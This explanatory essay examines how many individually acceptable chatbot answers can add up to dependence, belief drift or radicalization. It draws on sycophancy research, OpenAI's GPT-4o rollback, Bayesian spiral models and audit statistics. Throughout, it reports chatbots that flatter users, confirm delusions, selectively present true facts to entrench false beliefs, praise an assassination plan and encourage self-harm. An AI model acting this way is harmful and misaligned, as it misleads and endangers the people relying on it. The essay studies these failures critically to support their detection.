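# Who is responsible when many harmless AI answers add up to harm

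## Why harm can arise when every AI answer is acceptable

Cumulative harm from AI chatbots is harm that many answers cause together but none causes alone. Providers, the companies that design and offer chatbots, mostly check safety by looking at replies one at a time. That works for a reply that contains a recipe for poison, but less well for harms that build up slowly. One such harm is dependence, meaning use that a person cannot easily reduce and that displaces abilities, relationships or judgment the person values. Another is belief drift, a gradual change in belief that comes from the pattern of exchanges rather than from good evidence. The most extreme is radicalization, a gradual move towards endorsing or taking part in violent extremism. In principle, thousands of replies that a careful reviewer would pass could together cause any of these harms. How often they do is an open question,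 and a hard one for the auditor, regulator, judge or engineer who has to establish that such a harm happened and decide who is responsible.

### A test for cumulative harm

An output is one answer to one request. A harm is cumulative if removing any single output would leave the harm in place, but removing all of them would prevent it. The first condition rules out cases in which one bad answer did the damage. The second rules out harms that would have happened anyway, such as the isolation of someone who would have become a recluse even if they had never used a chatbot. Removing an output here means replacing it with what the person would otherwise have read or heard, since people who get no answer from a chatbot usually get one somewhere else.

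The idea that harmless acts can add up to harm is older than chatbots. Kahn (2024), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, starts with bad outcomes that arise when many separate acts combine without anyone intending to coordinate them. Such a harm is "essentially" aggregative when the outcome is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm attributable to each act. Sometimes the acts push a quantity past a threshold, as greenhouse gases may push the climate past a tipping point. Kahn illustrates cases without a threshold with the philosopher Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers", in which a thousand people each turn a dial that raises the current through a victim by an amount too small to feel, and the victim ends in agony. In other cases, quite different ingredients do harm only in combination.

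Kahn's definition is slightly wider than the two-part test because it also covers cases where the acts only just reach a threshold, so that one fewer would have prevented all the harm. Such cases will be rare among thousands of outputs. A bigger difference is that Kahn has crowds in mind, such as people who move into a cheap neighbourhood or drive to work, and who answer to no common authority. One provider's outputs all come from a system that one company trained and configured. Kahn treats that kind of case separately, on the ground that a collective agent that causes harm can probably bear responsibility for it. The torturers case is less puzzling when one agent controls all thousand dials, though how much less is a separate moral question.

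In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related distinction at a much larger scale. On the "decisive" hypothesis, AI ends or cripples civilization through an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, mass surveillance, and lost jobs weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this process to the buildup of carbon emissions that are each minor. Most of these disruptions are harmful in themselves, so her argument does not directly support the claim that harmless answers can hurt a user. It does explain why people who look only for a decisive event will overlook damage that has been building for years.

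### Where the small effects meet

In the simplest case, harm builds up over many answers to one person. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations this person accepts and supplies more of them, and the person finds it harder to consider others. The harm depends on the order and timing of the exchanges and on how the person changes along the way. Li and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not claim that it is typical.

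Small effects on many people can also add up to harm. Suppose an assistant answers parents' questions about the measles vaccine accurately but dwells a little on side effects. A few in every hundred parents delay the vaccine, the share of vaccinated children in a town falls below the roughly 95% needed to keep measles from spreading, and the town has an outbreak. Changing any one answer would not have prevented the outbreak. No parent's chat history would look alarming, and the change would show up only in figures for the whole town.

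Harm can also arise when one person follows advice from several services. Kahn describes a lake into which twenty people release chemical A, thirty chemical B and forty chemical C. Each chemical is harmless by itself, but together they form a gas that kills six people. Advice to a dieter might combine in a similar way. A calorie tracker suggests eating slightly less, a running app adds some distance each week, and a wellness chatbot praises self-discipline. Any of this would be fine on its own, but the person who follows all of it gets dangerously thin, and none of the companies has a record of everything the person was told.

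### How a chatbot comes to agree too much

Many worries about cumulative harm start from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can come from the way providers build chatbots, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains readably. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely.

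Much therefore depends on what goes into the score. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately but had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

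*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the general mechanism in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a scoring model learns from their choices. If they tend to prefer the answer that accepts the question's premise, the scoring model can learn to score agreement highly. Training an AI to maximize that score then makes it agree more, even when the premise is false.

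Two papers from the autumn of 2026 suggest that users' taste for flattery is only part of the reason chatbots flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded three large collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer only somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection and 1.5 in another, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training and found that, before any preference training, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. These were small models trained on prepared datasets, so the finding does not contradict OpenAI's account of its own mishap with live users' clicks. Still, a provider whose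 chatbot flatters people cannot simply blame its customers, because somebody also chose the training examples.

Without memory, a chatbot starts each conversation blank; with it, a bias can carry over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that can shape a new answer, and explains how users can review or correct the stored information or turn the feature off. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that also condenses many past conversations into an evolving picture of the user. The model itself doesn't have to change, because the software retrieves stored information and supplies it along with the new question. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests what can go wrong when chatbots use memory. For example, a belief the user voiced in March may sway the answer in September to a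 question that called for evidence.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The study used synthetic users and questions written to invite agreement, so these figures describe how sensitive the models are, not how often real users encounter the problem. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

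### What checking answers can establish

Output review means judging safety by checking answers one at a time against a policy. Providers use other models for much of this work. In October 2025 OpenAI described a system in which a grading model checks responses for content the company's policies disallow. One set of tests covers unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Researchers outside the companies often work in a similar way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, mainly scores the reply to a user's opening message. It notes that many harmful behaviours first appear later in a conversation, and it adds a smaller test of 229 longer conversations.

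Providers have also begun to look beyond single exchanges. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests conversations of several turns as well as single harmful requests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs of suicide, self-harm and harm to others from one conversation into another. These summaries are valuable because they help the system detect that a user may be in danger or dangerous, but they do not measure how a year of ordinary answers has affected that user's beliefs or habits.

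Li and colleagues define trajectory neglect as the mistake of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety work favours vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They argue that finding no unacceptable response in a sample does not show that the system is safe for sustained use. This is true even when the sample consists of long conversations, if the reviewers label only the final answer.

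Grading each answer separately can miss a difference between two systems, however many answers are graded. Suppose a user asks whether a friend's silence means the friendship is over. One acceptable reply says that it may well be, and another suggests a phone call. A system that gives the gloomy reply half the time and one that gives it 60% of the time both get perfect scores, because the scores don't record how often each reply is given. A reviewer who counted the replies would see the difference, but still wouldn't know how the replies affected users. Li and colleagues note that if a user grows more isolated, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to the assistant because of it, or both.

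Li and colleagues' position paper presents an argument about evidence and does not show that sustained use is harmful. They say that repetition can teach and support people, that good advice is supposed to change them, and that studies of AI companions have found momentary reductions in loneliness. An assessor therefore has to name the bad outcome before judging whether sustained use is harmful. The GPT-4o episode is also a weaker illustration than it might seem. Pre-launch tests looked fine and trial users liked the model, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and a better check of single answers might well have caught it.

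Some of the most distressing cases can be explained without a theory of accumulated harm. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, separate harms that arise only through prolonged exposure from those that a single wrongful reply inflicts. As examples of the second kind, they cite research in which chatbots responded badly to people in crisis and frequently facilitated self-harm. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes two suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion chatbots, without claiming that the chatbots caused them. It also treats the case of an eating-disorder support chatbot that repeatedly recommended weight loss and calorie restriction as cumulative. That classification seems mistaken, because telling someone with an eating disorder to cut calories is bad advice the first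 time. In many of the reported tragedies, including some now before the courts, at least some replies were harmful by themselves, and the ordinary notion of a wrongful act is enough to deal with those. Long use may help explain why the person trusted the reply.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. An assistant has 100 million users. Its answers lean slightly towards whatever view each user already holds, and every answer passes review. Some users bring up a false belief, such as that a common and useful medicine does more harm than good. Most of them already half-believe it, so the lean strengthens the belief more often than it weakens it. After a year, average conviction has risen by 0.1 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ; for the height of adult men, a tenth of one is about seven millimetres.

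Nobody would notice a change of that size in a friend. But people whose conviction is at least 3 standard deviations above the original average are in a harmful state, because they stop taking a medicine they need. Even a small shift in the average can move more people past that threshold. Removing any one answer would not prevent the extra cases, but removing the lean from all of them would. The example combines many answers to each person with small effects across a population, and for simplicity it leaves out other companies' services.

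Anyone who had to judge this provider would need answers to the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. What exactly is the harm, and how could so slight a lean produce it?
2. Can an investigator find the lean in records of conversations?
3. Does the lean change people, or do people who are already changing seek it out?
4. Who is morally responsible if no single answer was wrong?
5. Where does the law already treat many small acts as one wrong?
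6. How have courts handled claims about addictive feeds and chatbots?
7. What does the EU's Digital Services Act require of a very large service whose design creates a risk to society?
8. Which other rules name dependence or accumulated harm?
9. How should responsibility be divided, and which remedy fits?
10. How much of the case against such a provider do the evidence and the law support today?

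## Stating the harm and how it is supposed to build up

A critic of the invented assistant might say that it makes people lose touch with reality. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify the outcome, the comparison, the period or the people affected. It also doesn't explain why the change is bad or how ordinary answers could cause it. A critic who never settles these points can keep making the claim whatever the evidence shows.

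### What a testable claim must fix

Arguments about "AI psychosis" show the trouble a loosely defined outcome causes. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, complain that people apply the term to everything from falling in love with a chatbot to feeling that it puts them in contact with angels. One published definition covers any psychological or psychiatric symptom that starts or gets worse after intense or prolonged use of AI. By that definition, a man with an anxiety disorder has AI psychosis if he worries more and sleeps less after long evenings with a chatbot, even though he knows what is real. A usable outcome is defined narrowly enough for two assessors to agree on who has it. In the invented case, the outcome is that a person stops taking a medicine they need.

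Judging the harm requires a baseline, which is how often the outcome would have happened anyway. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of people who became confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Whether that is a lot depends on how often the same thing happens to people who don't use chatbots. If psychosis begins in even 20 people per 100,000 each year, a service with 100 million users will have 20,000 new cases a year among them however its chatbot behaves. Nielsen and Osler, by contrast, suggest that so many people now use chatbots that we might expect to see far more cases if chatbots could cause psychosis from scratch. Both arguments depend on rates that neither paper provides.

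The kind of study that could find the effect depends on how long the harm takes to build up. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that newer multi-turn safety tests tend to stop after five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A belief that develops gradually over a year would need a different kind of study again. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the reported cases are a kind of psychosis that comes on suddenly and passes within weeks. If so, those cases reveal little about gradual changes in belief, and a survey that returned to the same users after twelve months could miss them.

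It also matters who is supposed to be affected, because a claim that is false about all users can be true about isolated users or users with a history of psychosis. Those affected may include people who have never used the app. Ifländer and colleagues, for example, count the friends and relatives who lose out when someone takes emotional matters to a chatbot.

Stating the harm also requires a standard for calling a change bad. Nielsen and Osler warn against treating attachment to a chatbot as an illness, since companies engineer these products to win affection and we don't consider filmgoers ill for mourning a character. Ifländer and colleagues propose that an effect on someone's emotional life is a harm if, for example, it sets back their wellbeing or their ability to manage their own feelings, whether or not they recognize it as harmful. That last condition makes sense because a person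 who has slowly stopped caring about something may not miss it. But it also lets an assessor overrule a user who is content with the change. One safeguard is to judge the change by what the person valued before it began.

A claim also needs a mechanism so that it can be tested. If the AI's agreement causes the drift, impartial answers should stop it, but if lost sleep causes it, impartial answers late at night would do just as much damage. Nielsen and Osler object to the phrase "AI-induced psychosis" because it assumes the cause, much as "job loss psychosis" would.

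A testable version of the critic's claim might cover users who raise the false belief about the medicine over one year. The claim would be that more of them stop taking a medicine they need, because the assistant leans towards their existing views, than would have stopped if it had answered impartially. This may be false, but an investigator would know what evidence to look for.

### Telling the harms from ordinary change

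Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence. A blind woman who has an assistant read her post every morning relies on it heavily and would struggle without it, but it has added to what she can do. To tell dependence from this kind of reliance, an investigator could ask users to halve their use for two weeks and see who manages it, then check what they can still do unaided and whom they still see. Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the harms that can occur when nothing in the transcript looks unsafe. Ifländer and colleagues describe a slower displacement of human contact, in which someone used to a frictionless companion finds it harder to put up with people.

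Belief drift is harder to separate from learning, which is harmless but also changes beliefs gradually and often makes people more confident. The difference is whether the confidence follows good evidence, which an investigator can check directly where the right answer is known. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a number puzzle. Those who worked with an ordinary chatbot grew more confident and would have looked like the better learners by that measure alone, but only 5.9% of them found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen examples.

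When nobody knows the right answer, an investigator can compare people who started on opposite sides. If the same assistant leaves each of them surer of what they already thought, their starting points probably explain their added confidence better than the evidence does. Drift can also move someone towards a true belief, which is hardly a harm, so anyone claiming harm has to say what the belief leads people to do.

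The usual definition of radicalization is a problem because it covers both endorsing violent extremism and taking part in it. One person may come to approve of political violence but never commit any, while another with hardly any ideology may join an attack out of loyalty to a friend. A study of attitudes therefore cannot replace a study of attacks. Morrin and colleagues make a similar point about psychiatry, where the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and others whose thoughts seem cut off from reality may be no danger to anyone.

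Nielsen and Osler mention Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021 after his Replika companion had called his plan "very wise". He must already have had the plan when the chatbot praised it, so the reply may have encouraged him to act without forming his attitude. The reply would also fail any output review, so the case is a poor example of cumulative harm.

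### A model of belief drift

Chandra and colleagues set out to explain how agreement could lead someone into a confident false belief even if that person reasons perfectly. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts at 50%, and the researchers do not assume that the chatbot knows the answer either. Both know how the evidence behaves: any given fact favours safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. The conversation then proceeds in rounds:

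1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks at two new facts, which she cannot see.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it behaves sycophantically and makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, true or false. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
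4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Under that assumption, each fact in favour of safety multiplies her odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and each fact against divides them by 1.5. One favourable fact raises her confidence in safety from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. To become 99% sure of either answer, she must hear twelve more facts on that side than on the other. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she becomes 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

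With an impartial bot this almost never happens. Facts against safety turn up only 40% of the time, and the chance that they ever get twelve ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even in a conversation that never ends. Sycophancy changes the odds because the user's own opinion affects what she hears. If she happens to say early on that vaccines are dangerous, the bot tells her something that supports it, without aiming to persuade her of anything, and she becomes a little more likely to say it again.

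Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy (π). Spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial bot even when π was 0.1, and when π was 1, half of the users ended up certain of the falsehood. They also tested a bot that made things up at random. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level, because what it made up did not depend on what the user had said.

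Output review would catch a bot that invents facts about vaccines, so a bot that can only state true facts matters more for cumulative harm. This factual bot looks at two facts and, when it is being sycophantic, reports whichever better supports the user's stated opinion. Suppose the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot would report a fact on her side 40% of the time, but a bot that can choose between two facts will find at least one on her side 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Its statements are all true, but most of them support a false belief. If the bot selected facts this way in more than about 42% of rounds, she would hear more support than opposition whenever she voiced the false view. In the simulations, the factual bot caused fewer spirals than the lying one, but the rate still rose with the share of sycophantic rounds (π) and was already significantly above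 the baseline at π = 0.1. Removing one fact from a long run would rarely prevent a spiral, but removing the selection usually would.

Warning the user helped more. The warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its claims but not how often it does so. She starts by treating all values of π as equally likely, then uses the replies to work out both how far to trust the bot and whether vaccines are safe. The trade site PPC Land notes in *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* that the chart of spirals for warned users goes up only to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for unwarned users. With a bot that was free to lie, warned users still did worse than the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the bot flattered them so constantly that they recognized it, but with no reliable source left, they could only stay near 50%.

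When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, spirals were still more common than the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Warned users were worse off with the truthful bot than with the lying one. The researchers suspect that selecting among true facts is harder to detect than inventing false ones.

### What the model leaves out

The simulated user learns only from the chatbot and can't check its answers with a doctor, a newspaper or a relative, so she is much easier to mislead than most people. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, within what seemed plausible, and say that a user who starts out more confident of the truth spirals less often. The overall pattern is therefore more informative than any particular rate.

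The value of π for a real chatbot is also unclear. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough estimate from a 2025 study of leading models. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, that study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions, but only 14.7% of cases involved a model switching from a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks the true fact its user would like to hear.

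Chandra and colleagues argue that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people could resist, so if she is vulnerable, the rest of us must be too. This seems too strong, because the unwarned user reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the bot is impartial, and she gives every reply its full weight. Many real people half-listen, forget what they read or distrust computers on principle, and some of them would be safer than she is even though they reason worse. The simulations establish that drift does not require stupidity or wishful thinking, which matters when a provider blames its users, but they cannot establish how many people drift.

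A later model, from *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), allows for outside evidence. It combines how strongly the bot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery into a single feedback strength, *a*, and measures conviction on a scale, *H*, where zero means undecided. For a user with no prior leaning, conviction changes at the rate *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*, where *r* describes how readily the user moves between the two views without the bot. When *H* is small, sinh *H* is almost equal to *H*, so a slight leaning fades if *a* is below 2*r*. If *a* is above 2*r*, the leaning grows until belief settles into one of two entrenched positions, though strong and authentic outside evidence can still dislodge it.

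The two models have different implications for the invented assistant. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, even occasional sycophancy causes some additional spirals. In Ghosh and colleagues' equations, the same slight lean may barely affect most users but strongly affect the few whose feedback is already close to the critical strength. Neither team fitted its model to real users, so we don't know which model describes them better.

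Both models represent the harm as a change in one belief. They leave out praise, as well as the excessive use and social withdrawal that often accompany reported delusions. In the conversations that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines, chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Telling users they are geniuses may well affect whom they listen to about a subject such as vaccines, even though it gives them no evidence about that subject.

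Nielsen and Osler make the more basic objection that talk of beliefs misses a wider change in how a person experiences the world. Drawing on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, they argue that people get their sense of a shared reality from others who see things differently and sometimes push back. A chatbot can feel like such a person, but it has no view of its own and mostly goes along with the user's. Someone who spends enough time with it may undergo what they call existential drift, a gradual shift in what seems real and ordinary. The person may notice a growing gap between the world they share with the chatbot and everyone else's, or they may notice nothing because the chatbot's companionship hides how isolated they have become. This isolation can go further than a cult's, since cult members are cut off from the wider world but still have each other.

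Existential drift can occur without a false belief or an illness, and Nielsen and Osler think it matters little for most users, for whom a chatbot is one voice among many. They call part of their account speculative, and it is much harder to test than a claim about vaccines. But the account describes a change that a questionnaire about beliefs could miss. A man might answer every question about medicines correctly and still have stopped caring what his wife or his doctor thinks. An investigator could detect some of this by asking whom he last consulted about a decision and whether anyone's disagreement has recently changed his mind. Morrin and colleagues similarly want researchers to measure both how certain users are and whether they still consider counterevidence.

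### What a small shift does to a population

Suppose that conviction follows a bell curve among the invented assistant's 100 million users, and that each user's conviction rises by exactly 0.1 standard deviations. Users stop taking the medicine when their conviction is at least 3 standard deviations above the original average. Before the shift, 0.135% of users are at or above that level. Afterwards, the level is 2.9 standard deviations above the new average, and 0.187% of users reach it. About 52,000 more people therefore stop taking the medicine, an increase of 38%.

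The result depends heavily on the threshold. If people stopped taking the medicine at 2 standard deviations, the same shift would add almost 600,000 cases, an increase of 26%. At 4 standard deviations, it would add about 1,600 cases, an increase of 52%. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it is least reliable at the extremes, where there are few people to check it against.

Now suppose that 95% of users do not change at all and 5% move by 2 standard deviations. The average again rises by 0.1, because 5% of 2 is 0.1. If the 5% were otherwise typical users, the threshold is now only 1 standard deviation above their new average, and 15.9% of them reach it. They make up 0.79% of all users. Adding the 0.13% who come from the unchanged majority gives about 0.92%, or some 787,000 more people than before. If the 5% were not typical, the result could be almost anything:

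| Who moves, and by how many standard deviations | Rise in the average | Share above the threshold | Extra people in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.187% | 52,000 |
| A typical 5%, by 2 | 0.1 | 0.92% | 787,000 |
| The most convinced 5%, by 2 | 0.1 | 5% | 4.9 million |
| The least convinced 5%, by 2 | 0.1 | 0.135% | None |

An auditor who knew only the average movement per user could not tell whether the assistant had harmed nobody or nearly five million people, because the harm depends on which users moved.

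Average belief may stay the same even as each user becomes more certain. Batista and Griffiths analyse a chatbot that produces examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user proposes. They prove that belief in each hypothesis, averaged over users and the examples they might see, does not change: E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀), where *d*₀ is what the user knew at the start and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. Each user grows more and more certain of the hypothesis they proposed, but these changes cancel out across users, so a survey that tracked average opinion would find no effect.

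The idea that small shifts in whole populations matter comes from the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) distinguished why some people in a population fall ill from why the population has so much illness. The whole distribution of blood pressure was higher among London civil servants than among Kenyan nomads, so comparing one civil servant with another could not explain why high blood pressure was common in London. Rose also observed that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they accounted for about half of the cases because so many of the babies were born to them.

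Rose wrote that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if a chatbot's answers lean the same way for every user, comparing users who stopped taking their medicine with users who did not will show who was susceptible, but not what effect the lean had. To measure that effect, an investigator needs a comparison group that used a different assistant or none.

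Rose's argument works best when a whole population shifts together, as sometimes happens. In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, Rose and Day (1990) compared samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. They found that the average closely tracked the number of extreme cases, with correlations of 0.97 for alcohol intake and 0.85 for blood pressure. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, an analysis of surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries, found a different pattern for body weight. Heavier women gained much more than thin ones, so the rise in the average came with a large increase in obesity and only a small fall in underweight. We can't assume that beliefs about medicines will follow the first pattern.

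Applying the argument to political violence requires the further assumption that approval of violence and participation in it are points on one scale. *Incitement, genocide, genocidal terror, and the upstream role of indoctrination* suggests that indoctrinating a whole population pushes its average towards the perpetrators, which relies on this assumption. If approval and participation are partly separate, a shift in attitudes could leave the number of attackers unchanged.

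Harm below a threshold can also go uncounted. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* cites an estimate that as much as three-quarters of the social disability related to depression may occur in people whose scores are too low to count as cases. Users of the invented assistant who fall below the threshold of 3 standard deviations might likewise skip occasional doses, and a count of those who stop altogether would leave them out.

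*Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that when most cases come from a small high-risk group, concentrating on that group can work better than trying to shift everyone. In the version in which a typical 5% of users move, those users account for about 86% of the people above the threshold, but they differ from other users in how strongly they respond, not in their initial risk. *The High-benefit Approach* draws this distinction for medical treatment. Because these users began with the same spread of convictions as everyone else, screening for extreme beliefs on the day they signed up would have missed nearly all of them. An investigator could identify them only by following the same people over time.

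## Looking for harmful patterns in conversations

An investigator who suspects that the invented assistant leans towards its users' views can start by examining what it told them. Conversation records can show whether the lean exists, how large it is and which users encounter it, but showing that it changed those users requires a different kind of study. The provider holds all the records, and users can usually download their own. An investigator who can't get records from either can open an account and generate new conversations, or collect those that users have published.

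### How a lean shows up in a count

Suppose the investigator collects 200 answers to users who have taken a side on questions where the evidence is evenly balanced. An impartial assistant would side with the user about 100 times, but this one does so 120 times. Chance alone makes such counts vary, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The excess of 20 is therefore about 2.8 standard deviations (a z-score of 2.8). An impartial assistant would reach a count that high only about three times in a thousand, even though it could have given any one of the 120 answers.

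The z-score depends heavily on the size of the sample. If the investigator had only 20 answers and 12 of them took the user's side, the z-score would be 0.9, which is unremarkable. If 52% of the answers took the user's side, it would take 5,000 answers to reach the same z-score of 2.8. Few people ask a chatbot that many questions on which they have already taken a side, so an investigator would have to pool answers given to many users to find a lean that small.

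A high z-score can also mislead. Half is the right benchmark only if users are right half the time, and people who ask about their own trade are probably right more often. An investigator can avoid this problem by asking each question twice, once as a user who believes one answer and once as a user who believes the other, and counting how often the reply changes to suit the user. Answers from the same conversation influence one another, so 200 of them may carry much less information than answers to 200 different users. If the investigator tests a million users of an impartial assistant separately, nearly 3,000 of them will have a z-score of 2.8 or more by chance.

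### A provider's search of its own logs

Only the provider can count harmful patterns across all its users' conversations. Outside researchers depend on the provider to share its data, except where a law such as the EU's Digital Services Act gives them a right to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They had access to the data because two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

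They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. Merely losing a skill doesn't count, and neither does deferring to an expert.

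Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three matching categories:

- Reality distortion potential, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion potential, where the user hands moral judgments to the AI.
- Action distortion potential, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values.

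A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category and wrote summaries of the behaviour it found. Software grouped similar summaries, so the researchers could study descriptions of the groups without reading people's chats.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Severe potential in each of the other two categories appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also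 looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it.

Most of the severe cases are probably not cumulative harm. In the severe reality distortion category, the AI confirms delusions or makes up information. Some users who believed they were under surveillance, for example, got replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Output review should catch such replies. The invented assistant's slight lean would fall under "mild", which covers flattery and uncorrected small errors and is left out of the headline figures. The study does add some evidence about the order of events. In most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the distortion grew as the conversation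 went on, usually because the user sought validation, received it and built on it. In the other two categories, distortion mostly stayed level.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted or judged against their own values, perhaps because they regretted it, as many said they did. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Still, a provider that trains on such ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, risks rewarding the behaviour.

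The rated conversations also go back further, because Anthropic keeps them longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rate also rose within sensitive topics, so more people asking about those topics doesn't fully explain the increase. But people choose whether to rate a conversation, and the kind of person who does so may have changed. If newer models fail less often at simple tasks, for example, fewer people will submit ratings to complain about those failures, and troubling conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

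The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, which they attributed to privacy restrictions. This is the main limitation for studying cumulative harm, because someone who had a mildly flattering conversation every evening for a year would appear as 365 unrelated mild cases.

### Why most alarms can be false

When a harmful pattern is rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct ones, even with an accurate detector. Suppose the pattern occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of the conversations with the pattern (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of those without it (its specificity). In a million conversations, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 that contain the pattern and 9,990 of the 999,000 that don't. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms would be correct.

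An auditor who reported the share of flagged conversations would put the pattern at 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. The auditor could correct for this, but only with very precise error rates. If the specificity were really 98.9%, an auditor who assumed 99% would still get twice the true rate after the correction.

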